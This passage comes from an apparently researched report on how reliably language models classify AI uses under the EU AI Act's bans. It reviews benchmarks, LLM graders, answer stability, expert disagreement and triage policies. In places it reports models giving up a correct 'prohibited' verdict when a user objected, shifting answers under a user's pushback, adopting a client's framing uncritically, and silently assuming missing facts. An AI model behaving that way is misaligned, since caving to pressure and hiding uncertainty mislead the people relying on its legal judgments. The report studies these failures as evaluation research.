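Circular labels also change which cases are in the test. A scenario written to clearly violate a ban can't be indeterminate, and one written from a completed questionnaire has no missing facts. Models can then disagree with the labels only by making errors, so the score measures how well they avoid mistakes that a careful reader of Article 5 wouldn't make. Even so, 89% recall means that the classifier missed about 8 of the 70 scenarios written to be obvious violations. A current model would probably miss fewer, but a perfect score would be little evidence of how well it classifies the cases that lawyers argue over.

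The benchmark still includes some unclear scenarios. In one, "barely perceptible" visual prompts encourage people to upgrade a subscription, and Davvetas and colleagues weren't sure that anyone would be influenced. In another, a system manipulates social media content to influence voting. Annex III lists systems for influencing voters as high-risk, but the manipulation could make this one prohibited. Each scenario has only one label, so a model that chose the other defensible answer would lose a point. Davvetas and colleagues say that legal experts still need to validate the dataset.

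The classifier recognised only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios and probably labelled most of the others limited risk. One likely cause is that models have no article on minimal risk to look up. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes it as a residual category, meaning whatever is left after ruling out the other levels. Another likely cause is that the query asked for a rationale covering privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties, which would make almost any system sound a little risky.

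Some reference labels may also be wrong. Davvetas and colleagues based the limited tier on Article 50, which sets transparency rules, and on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems only, so a scenario labelled "limited" because of Article 10 is in the wrong tier. The confusion matters less for the bans than the F1 of 0.45 suggests, since neither tier is prohibited, but a single average over all four tiers (0.69 here) combines it with errors about prohibited uses.

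### Purpose-built assistants and a current model

In the newest of these tests, from November 2026, systems answer open questions instead of assigning a label. Virgolin and colleagues work with regenold, a German regulatory affairs company, which invited about 50 organisations to enter an assistant for the AI Act. Five took part. The organisers compared their assistants with three general systems. Two of these used OpenAI's gpt-5.5, released in the second quarter of 2026, one with web search and the other with retrieved excerpts from the Act. The test used the law as of 1 May 2026, so it leaves out the two newest bans.

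Each of the 110 questions had up to five criteria that a correct answer must meet, and gpt-5.4 judged whether each answer met them. In a harder version, a long scripted conversation preceded the question. After the first answer, the user objected that it might contain hallucinations, and only the second answer counted.

| System | Answers meeting every criterion | Same, after the user's objection | Expected references cited exactly |
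|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| gpt-5.5 with retrieval | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Pharos Labs | 89% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.5 with web search | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| Antifragile AI | 81% | 80% | 71% |
| Anonymous company | 81% | 85% | 68% |
| Unnamed model with built-in search | 71% | 77% | 54% |
| Anonymous university lab | 63% | 62% | 66% |

The last column shows results for the easier version. The top four systems differ by about one question in the first column. Pharos Labs had the best overall score, followed by Ansvar AI, but their lead over gpt-5.5 comes largely from shorter answers and more precise citations. After the objection, gpt-5.5 with retrieval gave the most correct answers. Buying a specialised assistant therefore doesn't guarantee more accurate answers, and three of the five specialised assistants did worse than gpt-5.5.

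With the objection, gpt-5.5 with web search answered about five fewer questions correctly, while the unnamed model answered about six more correctly. These totals don't show how many correct answers each system abandoned, and the harder version also changed the conversation's length. Still, no system's correctness collapsed, which is more reassuring than the case of the chatbot that gave up its "prohibited" verdict when a user objected.

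The two criteria that systems failed most often penalized cautious answers. One applies to a question about whether a system that structures information or removes duplicates for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The criterion requires a clear "no", and the judge failed 45 of 48 answers, many of which began "not necessarily". That is arguably the better answer, because the exemption from high-risk status doesn't apply if the system profiles people. The question doesn't specify whether it does, which makes this a missing-fact case. In the harder version, the scripted conversation includes an answer that explains this condition.

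Virgolin and colleagues concede that these criteria may partly reflect the annotator's preference. A human reviewer agreed with the model judge, gpt-5.4, on all 50 sampled judgments, but this shows only that the model applied the criteria as written. Its prompt included an instruction never to question them. Tuning an assistant to this benchmark would make it more decisive about Annex III but less accurate.

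Another criterion relates to the confusion in the previous benchmark. When models were asked to list the Act's risk categories, any answer that mentioned "limited risk" had to add that this is not a legal definition. The judge failed 33 of 48 answers.

### A model and an exam committee grade the same judgments

Knowing the rules is easier than applying them. Karp and colleagues tested three language models on both in 2025, using the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. The models had the same time limits as human candidates. GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on a set of facts, and the official committee marked it out of 100, with 50 needed to pass.

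GPT-4o then marked the same three judgments, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Author of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee: use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o: use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments, and would have disqualified them regardless of their marks for fundamental errors such as applying the wrong provisions or citing ones that don't exist. GPT-4o would have passed all three comfortably. A stricter pass mark wouldn't correct GPT-4o's marking, because it also ranked the judgments wrongly, putting Claude first and giving almost the same marks to a weak attempt and a hopeless one. In AIReg-Bench, where a stricter pass mark would help, GPT-4o was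 lenient but put the excerpts in roughly the right order. The committee's marks and GPT-4o's were close only for language and style. The committee itself found the judgments convincing until its members read them closely.

Three judgments are a very small sample, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The contrast with the law exams is still useful because GPT-4o was also one of the three graders there. Fan and colleagues tuned their prompt with legal experts, took the lowest of the three models' grades, and checked the result against human graders. They also found GPT-4o the most generous of the four models they compared. Karp and colleagues used GPT-4o alone. A company that wants a model to review the reasons behind its classifications would first need experts to grade a sample of the same documents, because a good result on other legal texts may not carry over.

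## Whether models repeat their answers and reflect expert disagreement

A test score records how often a model matched a reference answer, usually on a single try. It doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer again, whether other models would agree, or whether the lawyers behind the reference answer were divided. These are separate properties. Suppose a model clears the bus company's monthly driving course, which split its four lawyers two against two, 20 times out of 20, and five other models do the same. The answers are stable and unanimous, but they don't show that half of the lawyers disagree.

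Most of the evidence on these properties comes from other areas of law. Only one of the studies below includes questions about prohibited practices.

### The same question, asked again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 cases that US federal appeals courts had decided two to one. A model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names. The researchers asked each of three models every question 20 times in identical words, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

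| Model | Unstable questions (of 500) | Share | Answers that matched the court's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% | 46% |

These models are long out of date, so the rates don't describe current models, but the pattern still matters. Every question had divided experienced judges, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of them, so a stable answer did not mean the law was settled.

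Instability wasn't a clear sign that a question was hard. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with about 11 or 12 expected if their instability had been unrelated. Most of the instability was specific to one model. The study contains no easy cases, so it can't show whether models are less stable on hard ones. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the same interests differently.

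Newer models repeat themselves more reliably, at least on general questions about the AI Act. In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) compared standard ChatGPT with a version they had customised for small businesses, both running on GPT-5. Each system answered 100 questions three times. Ten questions were about prohibited practices and ten about high-risk systems, but the paper doesn't give separate results for them. Each system gave stable answers to 98 questions. However, an AI regulation lawyer found only 71% of the customised system's answers and 70% of ChatGPT's fully in line with the expected answers. Nearly all the others were incomplete rather than wrong.

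Three runs are also too few to detect moderate instability. If a model gives a different verdict one time in ten, the chance that three runs all agree is

$$0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73$$

With 20 runs, the chance falls to 12%.

### Small changes to the question

Employees who ask about the same AI system will rarely word their questions identically, so a company needs answers that stay the same when irrelevant details change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, tested ten systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, on whether a contract supports a given statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. They varied whether the system also saw other statements, whether it had to judge those too, and whether the statement being tested came first or last in the output.

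Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer to 12 identical requests on 29 of 30 contracts. When the 12 requests used a mix of the different layouts, its answers all matched on only 23. Its accuracy barely changed, because corrected answers offset new mistakes. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 for the answer last instead of first changed 14 of 90 answers, 12 of them from right to wrong.

A further test on 93 other contracts shows how often a system was wrong even though it had given the same answer 12 times, across all the layouts:

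| System | Contracts with 12 identical answers | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, a system for multiple-choice questions | 84 | 17 (20%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 11 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 6 (8%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 8 (11%) |

Jev repeated itself most often and was also the most likely to be wrong when it did.

The order of the arguments can also change a model's verdict. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had 20 model set-ups decide 15 cases that had split appeal courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each model read the facts and an argument for each side. When the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the set-up, and in 11% to 18% for the large commercial models. Eight set-ups consistently favoured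 one position, either first or second, while the others changed without a clear pattern. A model may therefore give a different verdict depending on whether the prompt lists the reasons for a ban or the reasons for an exception first.

Wording can have an even larger effect. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) studied whether models can judge the ordinary meaning of legal terms. When two versions of Llama-70B, an older open model, were asked whether they agreed with a negated statement instead of a positive one, their share of "covered" answers shifted by 44 and 46 percentage points. The paper warns of "prompt shopping", in which users reword a question until they get the answer they want.

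Users can also push a model toward the answer they want by arguing with it, without rewording their question. Suttle and Lillis first had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. With the larger of two reasoning budgets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when the argument appeared in a fresh prompt, and in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to the model's earlier answer. GPT-5.1 showed no such effect. The chatbot that dropped its "prohibited" verdict after an objection may have had the same weakness as Claude.

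*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, found that models started from the client's account and interests and then built legal support for them. If a provider describes its emotion-recognition software as a coaching tool, a model may analyse it as coaching without first questioning that description.

### Three examiners and 26 models

The most direct comparison of expert disagreement with the answers of many models comes from a study of Thai bar exam grading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three certified examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essays, which were five candidates' answers to each of three questions on partnership and company law. Grading essays isn't the same as classifying AI uses, but both involve applying a written rule to a text.

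Every grader received the question, the official grading rules and reference answer, and the candidate's essay. The rules sort essays into eight tiers based on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. Each tier has its own range of points out of 10. The table compares Krippendorff's alpha for the examiners with alpha for three leading models that the researchers had picked in advance: Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

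| Essays | Three examiners | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 and 3 (10 essays) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Question 2 (5 essays) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

Examiners and models were equally consistent on the ten essays whose scores the rules settled. The gap in consistency comes from three essays on the second question, which reached the correct conclusion but didn't name the section of the Thai code that the reference answer treats as decisive. The rules give a correct conclusion 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but they don't explain how to score this omission.

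| Contested essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Missing facts can't explain this split, since everyone had the same texts and all three models pointed out the missing section in every explanation. Of all 26 models, 22 gave the contested essays an average of at least 5 points, and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near Examiner A, with an average of 2.3, though it gave one of the three essays 5.5.

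Each of the three leading models also scored consistently when the researchers ran it three more times, with alphas from 0.88 to almost 1. The models agreed with each other, but none reproduced the strict reading.

More capable models may not fix this. Eight of the 26 models had also taken the exam, graded by examiners who didn't know that any candidate was a model. They scored between 8 and 20 points out of 30, and none of them, whatever its score, adopted Examiner A's reading when grading.

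The evidence is thin. The three contested essays share the same omission, so they amount to one disputed point, and only examiner A dissented on it. The researchers consider A's reading legitimate because the rules are silent. But they didn't let the examiners exchange arguments, so A might have conceded the point or might simply be a harsher grader. Many of the models didn't quite adopt the majority's reading either, and instead rated the reasoning "acceptable", a middle tier closer to B and C's grades than to A's. With only 15 essays, the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

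Still, the absence of the strict reading is unlikely to be luck. If a third of qualified examiners shared A's view and each model independently chose a reading at the same rates, the chance that none of the 26 would choose A's is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{26} \approx \frac{1}{38{,}000}$$

Either A's view is much rarer than that, or the 26 models' answers are not independent. Both are probably partly true, since many models learn from similar texts by similar methods.

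Removing the reference answer also lowered the three leading models' agreement, with alpha falling from 0.77 to 0.47. Companies that apply Article 5 have no official reference answers, so models may agree less often on the bans than they did on the essays.

### How choosing the best match removes the minority reading

A company that wants to automate classification will usually test several models against a panel of experts and pick the one that agrees with them most. The published scores of the Thai graders illustrate how this affects a minority view. The table gives the average distance from the examiners' median score for each grader and for an imaginary model that copies Examiner A exactly.

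| Grader | All 15 essays | Without the three contested essays |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Examiner A | 1.67 points | 0.75 points |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.88 |

On the 12 uncontested essays, the copy of a certified examiner is as close to the median as Claude and closer than the other two models. Across all 15 essays, it is much farther from the median than any of the three models. The company would reject it because of the three contested essays, for which the rules don't determine who is right.

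The same happens with yes-or-no verdicts on a ban, because scoring models against majority labels counts the minority's view as wrong. Choosing a prompt by that score, or training a model on majority labels, also favors the majority's view. The finished classifier then gives the majority's answer every time, and its users can't see that part of the panel disagreed. Taking a vote among several models doesn't bring the minority view back if the company chose all of them this way.

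Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model gives one meaning to a term that has several legitimate ones. Their examples include an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue. People also settle ambiguous terms, but Gur-Arieh et al. argue that an institution's interpretation usually has an identifiable author and a procedure for challenging it, while a model applies its reading on a large scale without either.

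### When agreement between models is informative

Agreement between models can be good evidence if there is a correct answer to find. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%, and models with different training kept giving the same answer. But when the parties had agreed to something commercially unusual, the models were right only about 60% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore better evidence of what contracts normally contain than of the terms of an unusual contract. When a ban in Article 5 is unclear, there is no removed term to check the models' answers against.

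On contested law, models tend to favour one side and rarely produce a minority reading unless the prompt steers them towards it. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models the facts and the central legal question of 110 US Supreme Court cases, each of which had a majority opinion and a dissent. The models chose the majority's answer 91% of the time on average, though they may have memorised some of the outcomes because the cases are public. When the researchers added a profile of the legal philosophy of the judge whose vote the model had to predict, the share of dissents predicted correctly rose from 9% to 41%.

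Language models can also decide cases differently from practising judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment on judges and law students. The judges had been more likely to rule for a sympathetic defendant, even though sympathy was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed precedent, as the students had. A panel of such models could agree on a case that judges would decide differently.

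Disagreement between models may be the more useful signal. For example, the nine models' split over biometric categorisation by the police matched a split in the legal commentary. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it gives lawyers a reason to look at any use that models classify differently.

### Separating real disagreement from noise

Combining what lawyers do with what a model does gives four possibilities:

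| | The model always gives the same verdict | The model's verdict varies |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers agree | Probably settled, though the model may repeat an error | Noise |
| Lawyers who know all the facts remain split | Hidden indeterminate case | A signal, or noise that happens to fall on an indeterminate case |

Filling in this table for Article 5 would take one experiment:

1. Researchers describe about 100 AI uses, some clear and some borderline, and include every fact that the ban's elements require.
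2. At least ten lawyers classify each use independently, element by element, and classify some uses again weeks later.
3. The researchers rule out errors and differences in caution, as in the bus company example, and count the uses on which the lawyers remain split as indeterminate.
4. Several models classify every use 20 times with identical wording. They then do so again with different wording, a different order of arguments and a user who wants the product cleared.
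5. The researchers compare how often each model's verdict varies on the settled uses and on the indeterminate ones.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 uses are indeterminate. If a model changes its answer on 12 of those 20 but on only 8 of the 80 settled uses (60% against 10%), the changes help identify indeterminate uses. If it changes its answer on 2 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 (10% of each group), the changes are noise. Either way, repeating the question won't reveal the indeterminate uses on which the model always gives the same answer (8 in the first example, 18 in the second).

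The panel needs to be fairly large. If a quarter of qualified lawyers hold the minority view, a panel of three will be unanimous 44% of the time by chance, and the use will look settled. With ten lawyers, this happens about 6% of the time. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) points out that a single label from each expert can't separate real disagreement between experts from each expert's own inconsistency, so repeat verdicts are also necessary.

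Researchers could also ask each model what share of lawyers would call the use prohibited, then compare the prediction with the panel's votes, which would directly measure whether the model reflects a split. Lail ran a similar test with GPT-5.6 Terra on 3,113 everyday sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The model's predictions of how the labels would divide were off by about three times as much as sampling noise would explain, yet its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. A model's stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for the panel's votes.

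## Handling unclear cases in automated legal triage

A model can answer a question consistently even when lawyers disagree about it, so a company that automates triage has to decide in advance how to handle unclear uses. It can ask for the missing fact, judge each element separately, report the range of expert views, decline to answer and send the case to a lawyer, default to caution, or seek guidance from an authority. Nobody seems to have compared these policies on Article 5, so the evidence for each comes from related tasks.

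Consider an invented company with 2,000 AI uses, of which 10 are prohibited. (The true share in real companies is unknown.) Its compliance classifier catches 90% of the prohibited uses and clears 97% of the rest, so the number it flags is

$$10 \times 0.90 + 1{,}990 \times 0.03 \approx 9 + 60 = 69$$

Only 13% of the flags are right. The classifier clears the other 1,931 uses, and one of those is prohibited.

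If the example also includes 40 indeterminate uses, all as hard to classify as the bus company's driving course, a classifier that must give each a single label might flag 20 and clear 20. The lawyers would then review 89 uses, and the 20 it cleared would look no different from the other 1,931 cleared uses.

### Asking for the missing fact

Models rarely point out missing facts unless told to. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on legal consultations that lacked decisive facts. In a pilot study, three leading models explicitly told the user about the missing information in only 4% to 7% of cases and predicted the verdict anyway in 34% to 41%. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites earlier research in which models silently assumed a value for an omitted fact 41.1% of the time.

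For the main test, Zhang's team wrote a complete and an incomplete version of each of 432 consultations based on Chinese civil judgments. The table gives the weighted kappa between three models' predictions and the court verdicts. In the third and fourth rows, the researchers controlled whether the questions brought out the missing facts.

| What the model had to work with | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
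|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete consultation | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| The same, with the model free to ask questions | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| The same, with questions that brought out the missing facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| The same, with questions that didn't | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| Complete consultation | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

Asking questions helped eight of the ten models in the full study, but their agreement with the courts was still 24% lower on average than with complete information. Asking about the wrong things gave worse results than asking nothing. The "user" was another model instructed to cooperate, whereas a product manager who wants a launch approved may be less forthcoming.

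A model can also ask many good questions and still fail to resolve the legal issues. In a *DLawBench* consultation about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 out of 1 for covering the facts and 0 for resolving the legal issues. It had adopted the client's theory that the employer underpaid wages, without first checking whether the bonus had any basis in the contract.

Asking for missing facts is easier under Article 5 than in an open-ended consultation, because the elements of each ban list the relevant facts. For call centre software, the company can put "Whose voice does the software rate?" on a form for everyone, so it doesn't need a model to think of the question. The form should ask about things people can observe, such as who receives the score, because Schnitzer and colleagues found that employees misread the Act's own terms.

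None of this helps with the 40 indeterminate uses, where the facts are already complete.

### Judging element by element

A clear "no" on any element rules out a ban, so lawyers don't need to argue about whether "engagement" is an emotion if nobody uses the software in a workplace or educational institution. Judging each element separately can therefore settle some cases that look doubtful as a whole. For the rest, it shows the lawyer which doubtful element to start with.

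The nearest evidence concerns German defamation offences. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), models judged social media posts one legal step at a time, and in a typical run they abstained on less than 1% of them. Under one prompt, however, Gemma-4 26B abstained 648 times, returning a request for more information at the first step, which checks whether the post has a target that the law protects. These abstentions were reasonable, since many posts said only "they" or "you". When the prompt included worked examples, the model was far more likely to give a definite answer, although the posts were just as ambiguous. A company that adds examples to make its classifier's answers tidier may also make it less likely to request more information when a case is unclear.

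Splitting the judgment also multiplies the chances of error. If a ban has five elements and the classifier recognises each of them 97% of the time, independently, it recognises all five in only

$$0.97^5 \approx 86\%$$

of prohibited uses, fewer than the 90% in the example. The company can reduce this loss by allowing "unclear" as a third answer and never treating it as a "no".

Some elements will stay unclear however carefully the classifier separates them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's criteria often assume that the provider or deployer will make a further assessment, and that the Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk. "Significant harm: unclear" may therefore be the most complete answer a classifier can give.

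### Reporting a spread of expert views

A classifier could report that about six in ten lawyers would clear a use, rather than label it "cleared". *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this approach in general, because training a model on one label per item forces it to express false confidence about ambiguous items. Reporting the distribution of scores also keeps the dissenting ones that a median hides.

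It is difficult to estimate how opinions would split on an unclear case. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence with judges' votes at the European Court of Human Rights and found limited alignment. The models it tested are old, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) also describes newer research on everyday labelling tasks as showing a partial match that varies by model. Article 5 has no judges' votes or published panels to compare with, so a figure like "60%" would be a guess that readers could mistake for a survey result.

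Even real votes need careful interpretation. Lawyers might split three to two because they read "safety reasons" differently or because one of them skipped a line, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates these causes in its statistical model of labelling. The company should therefore report the lawyers' reasons along with their votes. A manager learns much more from "Two of five think a course that prevents accidents months later is not a safety measure" than from "40%".

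A spread also doesn't decide anything. Somebody still has to say whether the company goes ahead when 40% of lawyers object.

### Declining to answer

*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, counts hedged replies and replies that list several perspectives as forms of abstention. This definition is too broad for triage, because the product team will read a paragraph of caveats that ends in "probably permitted" as clearance. The classifier therefore needs a separate "declined" output that sends the use to a lawyer.

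*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) is the best test of declining to answer legal questions. Each of its 5,314 questions gives a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, and asks which of five summaries describes what the earlier case decided. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct summary with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was a sixth option, "none". The study tested six ordinary language models and four "decision models", which return a probability for each option and no text.

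| System | Picked a wrong summary when the answer was "none" | Chose "none" when the right summary was there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30% | 26% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 57% | 2% |

Jev was the most cautious system, but it declined a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Training models to reason may not help, since *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a finding that it made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average.

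Using two systems worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. For the AI Act, this suggests sending a use to a lawyer when two different models disagree about it. That won't catch indeterminate uses that all the models read the same way. The test was also easier in one respect than applying Article 5, where an indeterminate use has no correct answer. Each test question had one, and a model only had to notice that it wasn't on the list.

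*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) suggests a similar division of work for medical messages. Clinics could evaluate automatically accepting low-risk labels when models agree, with audits. People would review every disagreement and every urgent label, even when the models agree. The equivalent for Article 5 is that a person should make the final decision whenever a classifier labels a use "prohibited".

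### A cautious default

A company can also treat every doubtful use as prohibited. This is cheap and needs no lawyer, but the company loses lawful products. It also depends on the classifier identifying which uses are doubtful. Telling a model to be stricter doesn't achieve that, as Marino and colleagues found with their "harsh" prompt.

A better way is to write the caution into an internal rule that is clearer than the law. For instance, the company can decide to analyse employees' voices or faces only to trigger an immediate safety alert. Bruno and Clara, who disagreed about the bus company's course, would apply that rule the same way.

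He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, show how to find out whether a rewritten rule really is clearer. They worked with rules for chatbots, adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its model Claude. One model judged whether conversations complied with a rule, under 12 different instructions for reading it, such as "narrowly" or "broadly". The researchers measured the split among these 12 simulated interpreters with entropy:

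$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y) \log_2 P(y)$$

$P(y)$ is the share of interpreters who reach verdict $y$. For a yes-or-no verdict, $D$ is 0 if all 12 agree, 0.41 if one dissents and 1 if they split six to six. Another model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those with the lowest average entropy. Seven people checked whether the new wordings had changed the meaning.

| Original rule for a response | Revised rule | Average entropy on 5,000 conversations |
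|---|---|---|
| Must discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Must not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Must respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | Must not infringe upon them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Must minimise overall threats to humanity | Must prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |

(The first two rules are shortened here.) Most of the seven reviewers thought the revisions didn't substantially change the rules' meaning. But a reply that explains the history of slavery without condemning it arguably breaks the first original rule and complies with its revision. The rule became clearer partly because it now requires less. A company that rewrote Article 5 this way could get a rule that everybody applies consistently but that permits something the Act bans. The company's internal rule should only ever be stricter than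 the strictest defensible reading of the ban.

The 12 interpreters were also a single model given different instructions, so they may not disagree where lawyers would. A company could run the same procedure with its own lawyers on about 50 past cases and rewrite the phrases they disagree on.

### Guidance from an authority or a sandbox

The remaining option is to ask the authorities. The Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision for a limited time. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, the authorities will examine "new and complex legal questions" with businesses before a product reaches the market.

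The main attraction of a regulatory sandbox is protection from fines. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Taken literally, this includes infringements of Article 5. However, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, participants remain liable for damage to third parties, and a court hearing such a claim could read Article 5 more strictly than the authority did.

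Sandboxes are also scarce. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that only Spain had one running in August 2025. Spain's sandbox opened with 12 high-risk systems, and 16 member states hadn't communicated any plans. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the 2026 amendment has since moved the deadline for national sandboxes to 2 August 2027 and allowed the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox with priority access for smaller firms. The bans already apply, so a company whose system is in use but may be prohibited can't simply wait for a place.

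Marcelin also warns that providers might choose the most lenient sandbox. Two companies with the same product could then get opposite guidance in two countries, which would move the disagreement from lawyers to authorities.

Guidance is most valuable when the classification of many uses depends on the same question. For example, clarifying what counts as a "safety reason" could settle how to classify a dozen of a transport company's tools.

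### The 2,000 uses under each policy

The effect of these policies depends on how well the classifier recognises doubtful cases. The table assumes it does about as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in Demir's test. It labels 24 of the 40 indeterminate uses as doubtful, and wrongly does the same for 77 (4%) of the 1,931 uses it would otherwise clear. Of the other 16 indeterminate uses, it flags 8 and clears 8. For simplicity, the table also assumes the same rates however the classifier indicates doubt.

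| Policy | Uses a lawyer reviews | Uses blocked without review | Indeterminate uses cleared unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for every use | 89 | 0 | 20 |
| Ask for the missing fact | 89 | 0 | 20 |
| Judge element by element | 178, with the doubtful element named | 0 | 8 |
| Report a spread of views | 178, with an estimated split | 0 | 8 |
| Decline and send to a lawyer | 178 | 0 | 8 |
| Cautious default for doubtful uses | 77 | 101 | 8 |
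| Decline, after an authority has settled 10 of the 40 | 170 | 0 | 6 |

Asking for facts makes no difference here only because the example assumes all the facts are known. In a real company, asking for them would probably remove many of the 60 false alarms.

The cautious default blocks 101 uses, of which 76 or 77 are indisputably lawful. Judging by element saves more work than the table shows, because if the 24 recognised uses depend on only five phrases, a lawyer can make five decisions and apply them to all 24.

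With a classifier as cautious as Jev, which declines 26% of clear cases, the lawyers would review 605 uses instead of 178. The number of indeterminate uses cleared unnoticed would fall from 8 to 6, and the company would have a one-in-four chance of catching the prohibited use that the classifier missed. Whether this is worth 427 extra reviews depends on how serious a miss would be.

### The review threshold

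Let $p$ be the probability that a use is prohibited, $c$ the cost of a lawyer's review and $M$ the cost of a miss, meaning that the company goes ahead with a prohibited use. Clearing the use without review has an expected cost of $pM$. Reviewing it costs $c$, if the lawyer always gets it right. A review is therefore worthwhile when

$$c < pM \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{M}$$

If a review costs €500 and a miss costs €500,000, a review is worth its cost only when the probability of a miss is above 0.1%. An average cleared use in the example has a 1 in 1,931 chance of being a miss, or about 0.05%, so the company should not review it. Reviewing all 1,931 would cost about €966,000 to prevent one loss of €500,000. If a miss costs €5 million, the threshold falls to 0.01% and the company should have a lawyer review every cleared use.

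If lawyers catch only a share $r$ of the prohibited uses they review, the threshold rises to $c/(rM)$. With $r = 0.5$, it doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Demir applied the same trade-off to legal citations, counting a wrong citation as 1, 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary review. A ratio of 10 implies a threshold of 10%, and even then the best policy for most pairs of systems sent more than half of the questions to a person. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of the ratio. For Article 5, where fines can reach €35 million or more, the ratio is probably much higher than 10.

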